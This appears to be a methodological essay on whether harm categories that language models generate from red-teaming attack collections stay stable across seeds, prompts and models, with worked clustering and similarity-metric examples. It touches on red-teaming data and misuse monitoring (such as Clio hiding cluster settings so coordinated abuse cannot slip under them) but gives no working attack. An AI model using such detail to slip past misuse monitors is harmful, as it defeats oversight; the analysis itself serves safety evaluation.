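# Stability of model-generated harm categories across prompts, seeds and models

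## How attacks are turned into named harm categories

Red teaming is the practice of attacking an AI system to find out what harmful output it can produce. When the system is a language model (a program that writes text in reply to text), an attack is a request or a whole conversation, and one exercise can yield tens of thousands of attacks. Few safety teams can read that many closely, so researchers use software to group similar attacks, and increasingly they use another language model, the labelling model, to name the groups. A harm category is a named group of attacks or reports that share one kind of harm, such as hate speech or the exposure of personal data. A generated taxonomy is the full set of categories this process produces, either as a flat list or in several levels.

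In 2022 the AI company Anthropic released 38,961 attacks on its own models. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) mapped these attacks and found a small cluster about animal abuse. *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024), by a team at Google, pooled a random sample of the same attacks with three other sets of conversations and sorted everything into twenty clusters, but no cluster's label mentions animal abuse.

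Human reviewers who tagged 1,000 of Anthropic's attacks also used an "animal abuse" tag, though rarely, so the data did contain such attacks. But the second team used only 3,767 of the Anthropic attacks, about a tenth, and these made up a quarter of its pool. It also used a different embedding, clustering method and naming method. Any of these changes could have removed the category, and the two papers do not show which one did.

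A cleaner experiment would keep the attacks fixed and repeat the processing. A run is one complete pass from texts to named categories, and stability is the degree to which repeated runs on the same texts give the same categories. In *Same Feedback, Different Answer* (2026), one language model repeatedly sorted the same 100 pieces of customer feedback, and on average more than half of its themes changed between two runs. This gives reason to expect instability with attacks too, although the figure does not carry over because customer comments differ from attacks in subject and style.

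### Three maps of attacks

Ganguli and colleagues made their 2022 map of attacks largely by hand. Anthropic paid 324 crowdworkers to make its models misbehave, gave them loose instructions and let them choose their topics. The researchers then turned each conversation into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. They plotted the embeddings in two dimensions, read attacks from different parts of the plot, drew ellipses around the groups they recognised and named them. One group contained 916 attacks that sought personal information.

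They also tried the opposite approach and gave reviewers a ready-made list of twenty tags. The reviewers often chose "Other", and the team concluded that a fixed list was unlikely to cover everything, which is the main argument for deriving categories from the data.

A year later, *Unveiling Safety Vulnerabilities of Large Language Models* (Kour, Zalmanovici and colleagues, 2023) automated both the finding and the naming of "vulnerable regions", groups of similar questions to which a given model tends to respond harmfully. The attacks were single questions, some from Anthropic's collection and some written by a language model. A separate model scored each response for harmlessness from 0 to 1, a clustering algorithm grouped the questions using both these scores and the questions' meaning, and a small language model gave each region a title.

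Clustering was a side task in STAR. Weidinger and colleagues had collected 8,360 conversations under detailed instructions and wanted to compare their coverage with that of Anthropic's attacks, a public hacking contest and real conversations that users had flagged. They fixed the settings in advance to avoid cherry-picking. Two reviewers labelled the twenty clusters independently and disagreed on two, which were settled by a third reviewer and a joint discussion. Those two clusters reflected what the model had answered, and their final labels concern refusals and a model's inability to respond. The reviewers agreed on every cluster that had a recognisable subject.

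Fixing the settings beforehand stops a team from generating many maps and choosing the one it likes best, but it doesn't show how much the other maps would have differed.

### From an attack to a point

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest public description of a modern pipeline. The system, also called Clio, is what Anthropic uses to find patterns, including misuse, in conversations with its assistant Claude. Most of its input is harmless, but the steps are the same for a collection of attacks.

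First, a small language model summarizes each conversation by answering a question about it in at most two sentences. The analyst chooses the question, which largely determines what kind of category can appear. Summaries of what the user wanted will group attacks with the same goal, while summaries of how the user phrased the request will group attacks with the same technique, whatever the harm.

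The model in turn selects what to keep in each summary. Tamkin and colleagues manually checked 200 conversations and rated 96% of the summaries accurate. Most of the inaccurate summaries were of long conversations with several requests. They left out some requests and tended to keep the more harmful ones.

Chance also affects this step. A language model gives every possible next word a score *z* and draws one at random, with probability proportional to exp(*z*/*T*), where *T* is the temperature. Lower temperatures favour the highest-scoring word more strongly. If two words' scores differ by 1, the higher-scoring word is about 2.7 times as likely as the other at temperature 1, and about 148 times as likely at temperature 0.2. Clio generates its summaries at temperature 0.2, so a repeat would usually give similar wording, but this isn't guaranteed.

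Some pipelines embed the text without summarising it first. Kour's team embedded only the attack question, while STAR embedded whole dialogues, including the replies, which explains how a cluster of refusals could form. Weidinger and colleagues warn that differences in style between models may have influenced their embedding.

In the embedding step, the same text put through the same embedding model normally gives the same numbers. But the choice of embedding model matters a good deal, because it determines which texts count as similar. Anthropic's 2022 team averaged internal values from the 48th layer of its own largest model. STAR used Google's Gecko, Kour's team used a public model that did well on a leaderboard, and Clio used another public model that represents each summary by 768 numbers. Kour and colleagues acknowledge that a different embedding might have given them different results.

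Some pipelines then reduce the number of dimensions, usually with UMAP. It links each point to its nearest neighbours and looks for a flat layout in which linked points stay close. It improves the layout through many small adjustments, some of them random. The seed is a number that fixes these random choices, so changing the seed alone can change the layout. The analyst chooses how many neighbours each point is linked to, which is five in STAR and fifteen in Clio.

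Distortion in the flat map affects the categories only if they are derived from the map. Clio uses its map only for display, so its categories are unaffected. STAR ran its clustering on the map itself, so any distortion carried over into its categories. The 2022 ellipses have the same weakness because the researchers drew them by looking at the map. UMAP also assumes that the data are spread evenly over some underlying surface. Weidinger and colleagues doubt that this holds for red-team data, because attackers concentrate on whatever works.

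### Drawing the borders

Clustering algorithms differ in where they put the borders between groups and in whether they use randomness. Three kinds are common in this work.

*K*-means requires the number of clusters, *k*, to be set in advance. It starts from *k* centres, usually chosen at random, assigns every point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points and repeats until nothing changes. Each round lowers the sum of ‖*x* − *c*‖², the squared distances between the points *x* and their centres *c*. It can stop at an arrangement that no small change improves, even though a better one exists. Where it stops depends on the starting centres, so a new random seed can move the borders between clusters.

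How much the clusters change between starting points depends on the data. If the attacks fall into tight, well-separated groups, most starting points lead to nearly the same clusters. Tamkin and colleagues, who use *k*-means, describe their conversations as a continuum with no clear gaps. Two runs may divide a continuum differently without either being wrong. They adjust *k* to the size of the dataset but keep its values secret, because abusers could use them to work out how much coordinated activity would go unnoticed by not forming its own cluster.

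Hierarchical clustering starts with every point alone and keeps merging the closest pair of clusters. STAR used Ward's version, which at each step makes the merger that adds least to the same sum of squares. Joining clusters *A* and *B*, with centres *a* and *b*, adds

|*A*| |*B*| / (|*A*| + |*B*|) × ‖*a* − *b*‖².

The clustering involves no random draw, so the same input gives the same tree. The analyst decides where to stop, and STAR stopped at twenty clusters so that people could inspect each one.

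The formula may also explain why animal abuse disappeared. At equal distance, the penalty for merging a group of 30 attacks into one of 800 is about a fourteenth of the penalty for merging two groups of 800, so small groups are absorbed more easily. STAR's twenty clusters held about 740 dialogues on average and at least 170 each, so a few dozen attacks on one theme were unlikely to get their own label unless they lay very far from everything else. This explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it.

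HDBSCAN, the third kind, groups points in dense regions and leaves scattered points unclustered. It determines the number of clusters itself, but the analyst sets the minimum cluster size. *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) set that minimum at fifteen. It found 14 clusters of requests in one set of successful attacks and 24 narrower ones in a larger set from a more aggressive search. Under such a rule, a hazard that appears in fewer than fifteen attacks cannot become a category. The algorithm itself involves no randomness, but a category of sixteen attacks would disappear if an earlier step moved two of them out of the dense region.

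Kour and colleagues offer the clearest view of what the choice of algorithm does to attack data, because they ran four methods on the same questions. The first clustered by meaning alone and then picked out the groups with harmful responses. The second discarded the failed attacks before clustering. The third changed the distance between two attacks *i* and *j* to

*d*(*i*, *j*) = *d*ₛ(*i*, *j*) + 0.1 (*h*ᵢ + *h*ⱼ),

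where *d*ₛ is the distance in meaning and *h* the harmlessness score of the response, so that failed attacks drift away from everything else. The fourth was a hierarchical method that refused to merge clusters whose scores differed too much.

For the model Falcon, the five most vulnerable regions had an average harmlessness score of 0.73 under the first method and 0.09 under the third. The third method sometimes found no regions. An analyst would have reported a fairly safe model using the first method but pockets of near-certain failure using the third. These differences are weaker evidence of instability than they look, because the methods pursue different aims and the team designed the later two to repair faults in the first two. The team scored each method against seven existing harm labels and did not measure how much the four sets of regions overlapped.

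### Names, levels and assignment

The labelling model that names a cluster usually sees only some of its members. In Clio, the model is given 50 randomly chosen summaries from inside the cluster and the 50 nearest from outside, and is prompted for a name of at most ten words that distinguishes the two groups. Because the examples are chosen at random and the model runs at temperature 1, both the examples and the wording of the name can vary between runs. Kour's team instead started with the most central question and repeatedly added the one farthest from those already chosen. This removes the randomness in choosing examples and gives outlying questions more weight.

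A name can also fit its members badly. One of Kour's regions has a title about stealing without being caught, but the three attacks the paper prints from it concern a fake profile for scams, a humiliating prank on a colleague, and stolen credit cards. A second labelling model might reasonably have called the same region "deception". The original category would then seem to have disappeared, even though the region still contained the same attacks. Two runs can also give the same name to groups with quite different members.

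Merging names into levels leaves still more to the model. Clio groups the cluster names into neighbourhoods of about 40 and has the model propose broader names for each neighbourhood, remove duplicates across neighbourhoods, assign every cluster to a parent and finally rename the parents. The analyst sets the number of levels *L* and the number of categories at the top and bottom. The size of each level relative to the one below is then

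(*n*_top / *n*_base)^(1/(*L* − 1)).

With 1,000 clusters at the bottom, 10 at the top, and three levels, the ratio is 0.1 and the middle level should have about 100 categories. The prompt lets the model return between half and one and a half times the target, so one run could produce 60 categories and another 140, both within the allowed range.

When proposing names and removing duplicates, the model is also instructed that "clusters that clearly describe harmful behavior are slightly preferred". This preference is sensible for a monitoring team, since a vague label hides what needs attention, but it means that harm is prominent in the finished taxonomy partly because of the instructions.

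The last step assigns each attack to a category. In Clio, an attack belongs to its *k*-means cluster and follows that cluster up the levels. In other pipelines, a model reads each attack and chooses from the finished list. Clio's prompt requires one parent for each cluster even where several would fit. The system shuffles the list of candidates so that their order does not systematically bias the choice, but this adds a little randomness. A different order is most likely to change the parent of a cluster that combines two harms, such as harassment and the exposure of an address.

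Clio's published accuracy figures measure recovery, the degree to which categories match a structure known to be in the data, rather than stability. Tamkin and colleagues generated conversations on known topics and checked whether the system assigned them to the right headings. It did so for 94% of ordinary conversations and 84% of those on harmful subjects. The test supplied the correct top-level headings, so the system only had to form the small clusters and file them under those headings. A system could do well on this test and still generate different headings each time it had to write its own.

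### Proposing categories without clusters

In a second design, a language model reads a batch of texts, proposes categories with names and definitions, and then sorts texts into them, without using the geometry. *Your thoughts tell who you are* (2025) applies this design to the written reasoning of AI models. A labelling model compares samples from two systems and lists the features that distinguish them.

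When this design is applied to attacks, the variation comes from different sources, because there are no starting centres and no flat map. The analyst sets the batch size, the wording of the request and perhaps a limit on the number of categories. The grouping of attacks into batches and the order of the batches are random, and the temperature adds further variation. The model determines almost everything else, including how broad a category should be and whether an unusual attack gets a new one.

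As a result, a rare hazard can get its own category from a single striking attack, whereas a minimum cluster size would have excluded it. But if that attack is in a batch with more conspicuous material, the model may overlook it, and no later calculation will recover it.

### Reruns on attack data

None of the three red-team papers reports labelling its attacks again with a new seed, a reworded prompt or a different labeller, and the Clio paper reports no repeat run either. As of December 2026, no published study appears to have rerun a red-team taxonomy in all three ways.

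Two recent papers come close to measuring how stable these categories are. In *SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), two labelling runs agreed almost perfectly on a small sample of attacks, but the model chose labels from a fixed list of attack techniques and did not invent categories. In *The Art of the Jailbreak* (2026), six models sorted attack prompts into categories and agreed very little overall.

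Studies that repeat their runs are easier to find for other kinds of text than for attacks. *How Well Do LLMs Generate Taxonomies in the SE Domain?* (2026) repeats the generation of software-engineering taxonomies five times, and *When Models Disagree* (2026) compares four models on public comments using five wordings of the prompt. All these fields share the same sources of variation, because *k*-means starts from random centres and a labelling model draws random words whatever the subject, but the size of the effect may differ.

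Attack collections contain both near-copies and one-off attacks, which could make the categories drawn from them more or less stable. Ganguli and colleagues found that about 50 of their workers had written some 80% of the attacks, and that some workers reused a template that asked for an insulting term, changing only the target and the term's first letter. Near-copies like these form a tight cluster that almost any method will find again. Attacks that one person tried once, or that mix several harms, don't form such a cluster, and a rare hazard is more likely to be among them.

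## When two runs count as giving the same categories

Rerunning a pipeline on the same attacks almost never produces the same taxonomy word for word, so researchers need a rule for deciding when two runs have produced the same category. The rule is hard to choose because a harm category has several parts: a name, a set of member attacks, a definition that sets its boundary, a count, and often a place in a ranking. Two runs can match on some of these parts but not others.

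### What can change

Suppose a team has attacks numbered 1 to 12. In run A, the pipeline puts attacks 1–4 under fraud, 5–8 under exposure of personal data, and 9–12 under harassment. A rerun might form the same three groups and change only the name of the last one, to "abusive messages".

A change in which attacks a category contains is easier to miss. If the rerun moves attack 4 to personal data and attack 5 to fraud, the names, definitions, counts and ranking all match those of run A, although a quarter of the attacks in the fraud category are new. Such swaps are likely with borderline attacks, such as a request for a fake bank message that tricks someone into revealing an address, which could go in either category.

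Two runs can define a category differently and still put the same attacks in it. One run may define harassment as threats against a named person, and another as any abusive message, including one aimed at a group. If attacks 9–12 all target named people, both definitions select the same four attacks. Comparing the categories' members can't reveal the difference, so an analyst has to apply both sets of definitions to new attacks, such as one on a religious minority, and preferably to borderline ones.

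A count tallied by software can change only if the category's membership does, but some pipelines have the model report the count itself, which can then change even when the membership stays the same. *Same Feedback, Different Answer* used model-reported counts and compared them for each theme that two runs shared. With Claude Fable 5, the two counts differed by an average of 11.6% of the larger count, while the shared themes kept exactly the same order.

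Rankings can also change when nothing else does. Each of the three categories in run A contains four attacks, so a model that has to list them by importance can choose any order without contradicting the counts. The customer-feedback study scored changes of order as (1 − *τ*)/2, where *τ* is Kendall's rank correlation. When there are no ties, *τ* is the share of category pairs that both runs put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The score is 0 for the same order and 1 for a complete reversal.

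Claude Fable 5 scored 0.000 on ranking, although more than half of its themes had no match in the other run. The ranking score covers only the themes that two runs share, and it is undefined if they share fewer than two. For the same model on 1,000 comments, the researchers could calculate it for only 72 of 135 pairs of runs. A ranking score therefore means little without the number of pairs it is based on.

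In the same study, one system looked up its answers in a stored taxonomy, and whenever a theme appeared in two runs, its count was identical. The examples it cited for those themes still changed a good deal, scoring 0.46 on a scale from 0 (the same examples) to 1 (none in common). Each answer cited at most five comments per theme, so this score measures the change in cited examples and is only weak evidence of whether the full set of comments under each theme changed.

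### Counting pairs of attacks

Now suppose run B sorts the same twelve attacks into only two categories, "impersonation and fraud" (attacks 1–6) and "abuse of individuals" (attacks 7–12). The overlaps are as follows.

| Run A | Impersonation and fraud (run B) | Abuse of individuals (run B) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Exposure of personal data | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Harassment | 0 | 4 | 4 |
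| Total | 6 | 6 | 12 |

The Rand index leaves names aside and looks at every pair of attacks. Twelve attacks make 66 pairs. Each cell with *n* attacks contributes *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs that are together in both runs, which gives *N*₁₁ = 6 + 1 + 1 + 6 = 14. Another 4 pairs are together only in run A (*N*₁₀), 16 are together only in run B (*N*₀₁), and 32 are apart in both (*N*₀₀). The index is the share of pairs on which the runs agree:

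*R* = (*N*₁₁ + *N*₀₀) / (*N*₁₁ + *N*₁₀ + *N*₀₁ + *N*₀₀) = 46/66 ≈ 0.70.

This score looks high partly because 32 of the 46 agreements are pairs that both runs kept apart. *The Impact of Random Models on Clustering Similarity* (Gates and Ahn, 2017) explains that such pairs increasingly dominate the index as the collection grows. The effect is large in a taxonomy with many categories. If two runs each sort a big collection into twenty equal categories at random, any given pair is together with probability 0.05 in each run. The expected Rand index is then 0.05² + 0.95², or about 0.90, even though the two taxonomies are unrelated.

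The adjusted Rand index (ARI) subtracts the agreement that chance would produce:

ARI = (*R* − *E*[*R*]) / (1 − *E*[*R*]),

where *E*[*R*] is the average Rand index over random groupings. The usual calculation keeps the number and sizes of the categories in each run and shuffles the attacks among them. For the twelve attacks, *E*[*R*] is 0.52 and the ARI is (0.697 − 0.521)/(1 − 0.521), or 0.37. Identical groupings score 1, groupings that agree only as often as chance predicts score 0, and worse-than-chance agreement gives a negative number.

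The adjustment can reverse a practical decision. Gösgens, Tikhonov and Prokhorenkova (2019), in *Systematic Analysis of Cluster Similarity Indices*, compared two algorithms that a news service could use to group articles into events, scoring each against a grouping made by hand. The first algorithm scored slightly higher on the plain Rand index, 0.9915 to 0.9901, with both close to the maximum of 1. The second scored higher on the ARI, 0.62 to 0.60, and also did better when the researchers tried both on live users.

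The ARI also has a weakness because its value depends on the choice of random groupings. The usual version shuffles attacks among clusters of fixed size. Gates and Ahn object that this is the wrong comparison for repeated *k*-means runs, because *k*-means fixes the number of clusters but lets their sizes vary. They derive alternatives. If the random groupings have three and two categories of any size, the adjusted score for the twelve attacks is 0.39, close to the usual 0.37. If they include every possible way of grouping the attacks, it falls to −0.12. Most of those groupings contain many small categories, so two attacks are usually in different categories in both groupings, and the chance level rises to 0.73. The second alternative makes little sense when the analyst has set the number of categories in advance, but papers rarely state which random groupings their ARI assumes.

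Both indices also require each run to put every attack in exactly one category, but some pipelines let an attack belong to several. HDBSCAN can leave attacks unclustered, so an analyst has to decide whether to treat them as one group, treat each as its own group, or drop them. Treating them as one group can raise the score simply because both runs failed to place the same attacks.

The ARI does not depend on category names, so it can fall even when the list of categories looks stable. For example, a third run could use run A's three names but assign attacks 1, 2, 5 and 9 to fraud, 3, 6, 7 and 10 to personal data, and the remaining four to harassment. Each category would have as many attacks as in run A and keep two of its original members, but the ARI between the two runs would be −0.15.

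### Measuring lost information

Meilă, in *Comparing Clusterings by the Variation of Information*, proposed a measure based on how much one grouping reveals about the other. It uses entropy, *H*, which expresses in bits how uncertain someone is about the category of an attack picked at random:

*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*,

where *p* is the share of attacks in each category. Run A has three equal categories and an entropy of 1.585 bits. Run B has two equal categories and an entropy of 1 bit. The mutual information, *I*, is the amount by which knowing an attack's category in one run reduces the uncertainty about its category in the other, and here it is 0.667 bits. The variation of information is

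VI = *H*(*A*) + *H*(*B*) − 2*I*(*A*, *B*) = 1.585 + 1 − 1.333 ≈ 1.25 bits.

Of the total, 0.33 bits is the uncertainty about an attack's category in run B when its category in run A is known, and all of it comes from the personal-data attacks. The other 0.92 bits is the uncertainty about the category in run A when the category in run B is known, because an attack in either run B category could come from two run A categories. The difference shows that run B is coarser, which the ARI does not show.

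Identical groupings have a VI of 0. The maximum grows with the number of attacks, from log₂ 12, or 3.58 bits, for twelve attacks to more than 15 bits for all of Anthropic's 2022 collection. A VI of 1.25 therefore doesn't mean the same thing in datasets of different sizes.

The VI's lack of a fixed worst score is inconvenient, but it makes room for a useful property. Meilă (2005), in *Comparing Clusterings*, showed that if only the harassment attacks regroup, the effect on the VI depends on how they regroup and on harassment's share of the collection, but not on how the other attacks are arranged. With the ARI, the effect of the same change also depends on how the pipeline grouped everything else. Meilă also proved that a reasonable symmetric measure can't combine the VI's independence from other categories with both a fixed worst score and a total that adds up consistently when categories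 split or merge one step at a time.

Meilă concluded that looking for a single best measure for comparing clusterings is probably pointless. Gösgens and colleagues ran eight clustering algorithms on sixteen public datasets and used different measures to judge which of two algorithms came closer to a reference grouping. The adjusted Rand index (ARI) and the variation of information (VI) disagreed in almost 40% of cases. Those datasets weren't collections of attacks, and a stability study compares runs with each other rather than with a reference grouping. Still, both measures use the same formulas in either setting, so a claim that one pipeline is more stable than another may depend on the choice of measure.

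Gösgens and colleagues recommend a less common measure, the ordinary correlation between two lists, one per run, that mark each pair of attacks with a one if the run groups them together and a zero if it doesn't. For runs A and B the correlation is 0.40, close to the ARI. It meets every requirement on their list except being a true distance, and they provide a conversion that turns it into one.

A rare hazard can disappear from a taxonomy without changing any of these scores much. Suppose run A has ten categories of 800 attacks each and an eleventh with 30 attacks on animal abuse. Run B is identical except that it merges the 30 into one of the large categories. The ARI is 0.996 and the VI is about 0.02 bits. Almost any reader would call the two taxonomies the same, but a team worried about animal abuse would have lost the category it needed. The ARI barely drops because it counts pairs of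 attacks, and the 30 attacks make only 435 pairs among themselves, while each large category makes 319,600.

### Following one category at a time

To find out whether a particular category survived, an analyst can compare its members with those of every category in the other run and keep the best match. The Jaccard index divides the number of attacks two categories share by the number that belong to either:

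*J*(*A*ᵢ, *B*ⱼ) = |*A*ᵢ ∩ *B*ⱼ| / |*A*ᵢ ∪ *B*ⱼ|.

Run A's fraud category shares four attacks with run B's "impersonation and fraud", and the two categories contain six distinct attacks in total, so its best Jaccard is 4/6, or 0.67. Harassment also scores 0.67. Exposure of personal data shares only two attacks with each of run B's categories, and each union contains eight, so its best score is 0.25. That category is lost, although all its attacks are still in the data with the same text. In the example with 30 animal-abuse attacks, the loss is obvious because the lost category scores 30/830, or 0.04.

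Christian Hennig developed a version of this method that judges each cluster separately. He pointed out that a single clustering can contain both very stable and extremely unstable clusters, which an average across all the clusters will not show. R Documentation's *Clusterwise cluster stability assessment by resampling*, the manual for Hennig's software, treats a cluster as "dissolved" when its best Jaccard similarity is 0.5 or less. A stable cluster should average at least 0.75. An average between 0.6 and 0.75 may indicate a real pattern, but it is highly doubtful which items belong to it. The manual also cautions that a stable cluster may not be a valid one.

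By that standard, the personal-data category dissolved, and the two remaining categories fall in the doubtful range. But the bands don't transfer exactly to reruns. Hennig's method draws a new sample of the data each time, with 100 samples recommended, and the upper bands apply to the average over those samples. A rerun keeps every attack and changes only the processing, and one pair of runs gives a single number, not an average. Anyone using the 0.75 mark for reruns should apply it to an average over many runs, and even then it is only a convention.

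The 0.5 threshold is easier to justify when each attack belongs to only one category. If a category in one run has a Jaccard index above 0.5 with a category in another run, the second category must contain more than half of the first category's attacks. No other category in the second run can also contain more than half of them, so the match is unique. At or below 0.5, the choice of match can be arbitrary, as it is for the personal-data category, which overlaps equally with both categories in run B.

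The direction of the comparison also matters. Starting from run B, the best match for "impersonation and fraud" is fraud, and the best match for "abuse of individuals" is harassment, both at 0.67. Every category in run B appears to have a fairly good counterpart in run A, and the comparison doesn't reveal the lost category. An analyst who starts from the shorter taxonomy will tend to miss mergers, so the comparison has to be made in both directions.

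### Matching the names

Many pipelines produce a list of categories without recording which attacks belong to each, and then only the names and descriptions are available for comparison. Exact wording is too strict a test, since "fraud" and "scams" would count as different. Researchers instead turn each name into an embedding and calculate the cosine similarity between the embeddings *u* and *v*:

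cos(*u*, *v*) = *u* · *v* / (‖*u*‖ ‖*v*‖).

The similarity between two category names is 1 when their vectors point in the same direction and about 0 when they are unrelated. Two names count as the same category if their similarity exceeds the matching threshold.

A broad category name may exceed the similarity threshold with several narrower ones. For example, "abuse of individuals" could resemble both "harassment" and "exposure of personal data". *Position* (Yi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a review of 56 studies that used language models to find themes in text, describes the same difficulty in comparing themes from people with themes from models, which often overlap only in part. The review recommends matching the two lists to maximise total similarity, with at most one partner per theme. For repeated runs, it suggests checking the assignment of texts separately with the ARI or the VI.

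The customer-feedback study used a similar procedure on theme names. It discarded every pair of names with a similarity below 0.82, found the largest possible number of one-to-one matches among the rest, and chose the arrangement with the highest total similarity if several were possible. This order of priorities means that two passable matches beat a single excellent one. From the number of matches, *M*, the study then calculated theme churn:

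theme churn = 1 − 2*M* / (*K*₁ + *K*₂),

where *K*₁ and *K*₂ are the numbers of categories in the two runs. It is 0 when every category finds a partner and 1 when none does.

Suppose an embedding model gives "fraud" and "impersonation and fraud" a similarity of 0.85, gives "harassment" and "abuse of individuals" 0.78, and scores every other pair much lower. With a threshold of 0.82, only one pair matches, and the churn is 1 − 2/5, or 0.6. With a threshold of 0.76, both pairs match, and the churn is 1 − 4/5, or 0.2. The categories, their members and their names are the same in both calculations, so the threshold alone can make a pair of runs look mostly unstable or mostly stable. On real customer feedback, raising the threshold from 0.76 to 0.90 more than doubled one model's average churn.

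No threshold can bring the churn between runs A and B below 0.2, because three categories can't be matched one-to-one with two. Churn therefore counts a merger as a loss, even if the broader category completely covers the old one. This is the right result for a team that needs a separate personal-data category, but it's misleading if the team only wants to know whether the taxonomy covers those attacks.

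A cosine similarity of 0.82 from one embedding model doesn't represent the same closeness of meaning as 0.82 from another, and Yi and colleagues note that this often makes studies reporting the same measure hard to compare. The score also depends on whether category names or descriptions are embedded. Names are short and change easily with a synonym. Descriptions contain more of the meaning, but also more wording that is common to every category.

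### High agreement with themes that come and go

One experiment shows how far these measures can diverge on real output. Jain, Adeyinka and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-LLM Thematic Analysis with Dual Reliability Metrics*, had three language models find themes in an interview with a therapist who combines art therapy with ketamine treatment. Each model analysed the interview six times at temperature 0.7, using a new seed each time. The researchers also put the seed in the prompt as a run label, so the prompt varied very slightly too.

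They summarised agreement with two numbers. One was the cosine similarity between theme descriptions. The other was Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance in the same way as the ARI:

*κ* = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ the agreement expected by chance. In this case the two runs were supposed to agree on whether each theme was present or absent. Kappa was 0.84 or higher for all three models, a level that researchers conventionally call "almost perfect".

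The team also extracted consensus themes. It grouped descriptions from different runs when their cosine similarity exceeded 0.70 and kept the groups that appeared in at least three of the six runs. A theme's recurrence rate is the fraction of runs in which it appears.

| Model | Mean kappa | Mean cosine similarity | Runs containing each consensus theme, out of six | Mean recurrence rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
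| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.907 | 95.3% | 5, 5, 4, 3, 3, 3 | 64% |
| GPT-4o | 0.853 | 92.6% | 5, 5, 4, 3, 3 | 67% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.842 | 92.1% | 6, 5, 4, 4 | 79% |

Gemini had the highest kappa and cosine similarity, but none of its themes appeared in all six runs, and half of its consensus themes appeared in only three. Ranking the models by mean recurrence reverses their ranking by kappa. This is weak evidence about the models, because the lists are short and differ in length. The recurrence rates are also inflated, because the rule removes every theme that appeared in only one or two runs, which makes 50%, the lower end of Gemini's range, the lowest rate possible.

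Based on the recurrence counts, a Gemini run contained an average of 3.8 of the six consensus themes, and two runs shared an average of 2.3. This gives a rough estimate of theme churn of about 0.39, excluding themes that fell below the cutoff.

Gemini's kappa of 0.907 is too high for these counts. Six runs make 15 pairs. If a theme appears in five runs, ten pairs agree that it is present, and if it appears in only one, ten pairs agree that it is absent. Any theme that appears in some runs but not all therefore produces agreement in at most ten pairs, or 67%, and the average for Gemini's six consensus themes is 50%. Kappa can't be higher than the observed agreement, so a mean of 0.907 must come from some other way of matching themes. The published description of the software mentions two shortcuts that might be responsible, a simple comparison of text strings when the output contains many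 themes and a limit on the number of pairs sampled.

The cosine figures have a more general problem. All the themes come from one interview, so every description mentions therapy, clients, art or ketamine, and even unrelated themes have fairly similar embeddings. Comparing whole outputs strengthens this effect. Suppose each run produces six themes, two different themes always have a cosine of 0.5 because of their common subject, and an analyst averages the six embeddings before comparing runs. If two runs have *m* themes in common, the cosine between their averages is

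(0.5 + 0.5*m*/36) / (0.5 + 0.5/6).

When the two runs share three themes, the result is 0.93, even though the churn is 0.5. When they share none, the result is still 0.86. Averaging keeps what all the themes have in common and cancels much of what distinguishes them, so the comparison mostly shows that both runs analysed the same interview.

Jain and colleagues started from individual descriptions and don't say how they combined the results into one figure for each pair of runs. This calculation therefore illustrates the mechanism but doesn't reconstruct their 95.3% average. In their chart of the Gemini runs, most pairs fall between 0.78 and 0.91, which is hard to reconcile with that average.

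The consensus rule can overstate or understate how often a theme recurs. Two descriptions can each be similar to a third without being similar to each other. If description X has a cosine of 0.70 with Y, and Y has 0.70 with Z, then X and Z could in principle be unrelated, with a cosine as low as −0.02. A rule that links X to Y and Y to Z would still count all three as one theme and overstate its recurrence.

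But a theme can also seem to be missing from a run only because it is worded differently. The paper lists "Creative Liberation" as a theme that GPT-4o and Claude found but that is missing from Gemini's consensus list. Claude describes clients who overcome perfectionism and make a creative breakthrough. Gemini's list includes "Overcoming Creative Blocks", about a client who overcame perfectionism and began to paint extensively. Many readers would call these the same theme.

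For red teaming, the experiment is useful mainly as a warning about the measures. It covers a single interview, so its 50–83% recurrence range doesn't estimate recurrence for harm categories. The models also didn't assign a fixed set of texts to the themes, so the experiment can't provide an ARI or a best-match Jaccard. Cosine similarity is likely to be inflated for attack data too, because descriptions of harm categories repeat the same vocabulary of harmful requests, users and victims. Two taxonomies could score above 0.9 on that vocabulary alone, even if only one has a category for exposed personal data.

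## Rerunning with only the seed changed

The simplest test of stability is to repeat the run with new random draws while keeping the attacks, prompts and models fixed, so any difference between the resulting taxonomies comes from chance. Researchers who have run this test on other kinds of text report anything from near-complete agreement to very little, partly because their pipelines involve randomness at different steps.

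### Random starts in clustering

Four attacks are enough to show how *k*-means can cluster the same data in two different ways. Two attacks concern fraud and two concern harassment, and each pair consists of a direct request and a request framed as a story. In the embedding, changing the harm shifts an attack by 3 units and changing the form shifts it by 2 units in a perpendicular direction, so the four points form a rectangle. An analyst asks for two clusters.

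Grouping by harm gives a sum of squares of 4, and grouping by form gives 9. *K*-means can stop at either, because every attack is already closest to its own centre. When it starts from two of the four attacks, four of the six possible pairs lead to the grouping by harm, because the two attacks have different harms. The other two pairs share a harm and lead to the grouping by form, so a third of seeds would produce categories like "direct requests" and "fictional scenarios", with no category for fraud. The ARI between the two groupings is −0.5.

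Common software runs *k*-means from several starts and keeps the result with the lowest sum. With ten starts, all of them would go wrong in only about one in 59,000 runs of this example. Restarts help less when many arrangements have almost the same sum, which is likely for data without clear gaps. *Holistic Evaluations of Topic Models* (Compton, 2025) describes *k*-means as repeatable once the analyst has set *k*, but that is true only if the analyst also fixes the starting centres.

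UMAP introduces randomness before the clustering begins. At each step it pulls a linked pair of points together and pushes one of them away from a few randomly drawn points. Two layouts can both keep neighbours close, but one may leave a gap between requests for phishing emails and requests for fake invoices, while the other has a few points connecting the two groups. HDBSCAN could then find two categories in the first layout and only one in the second.

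BERTopic, a widely used program, combines UMAP and HDBSCAN in this way. Compton ran it 1,140 times on two collections. On the larger collection, the number of sentences left without a topic ranged from 41,846 to 62,180. But the settings varied along with the random draws, so the range doesn't show how much the seed contributed.

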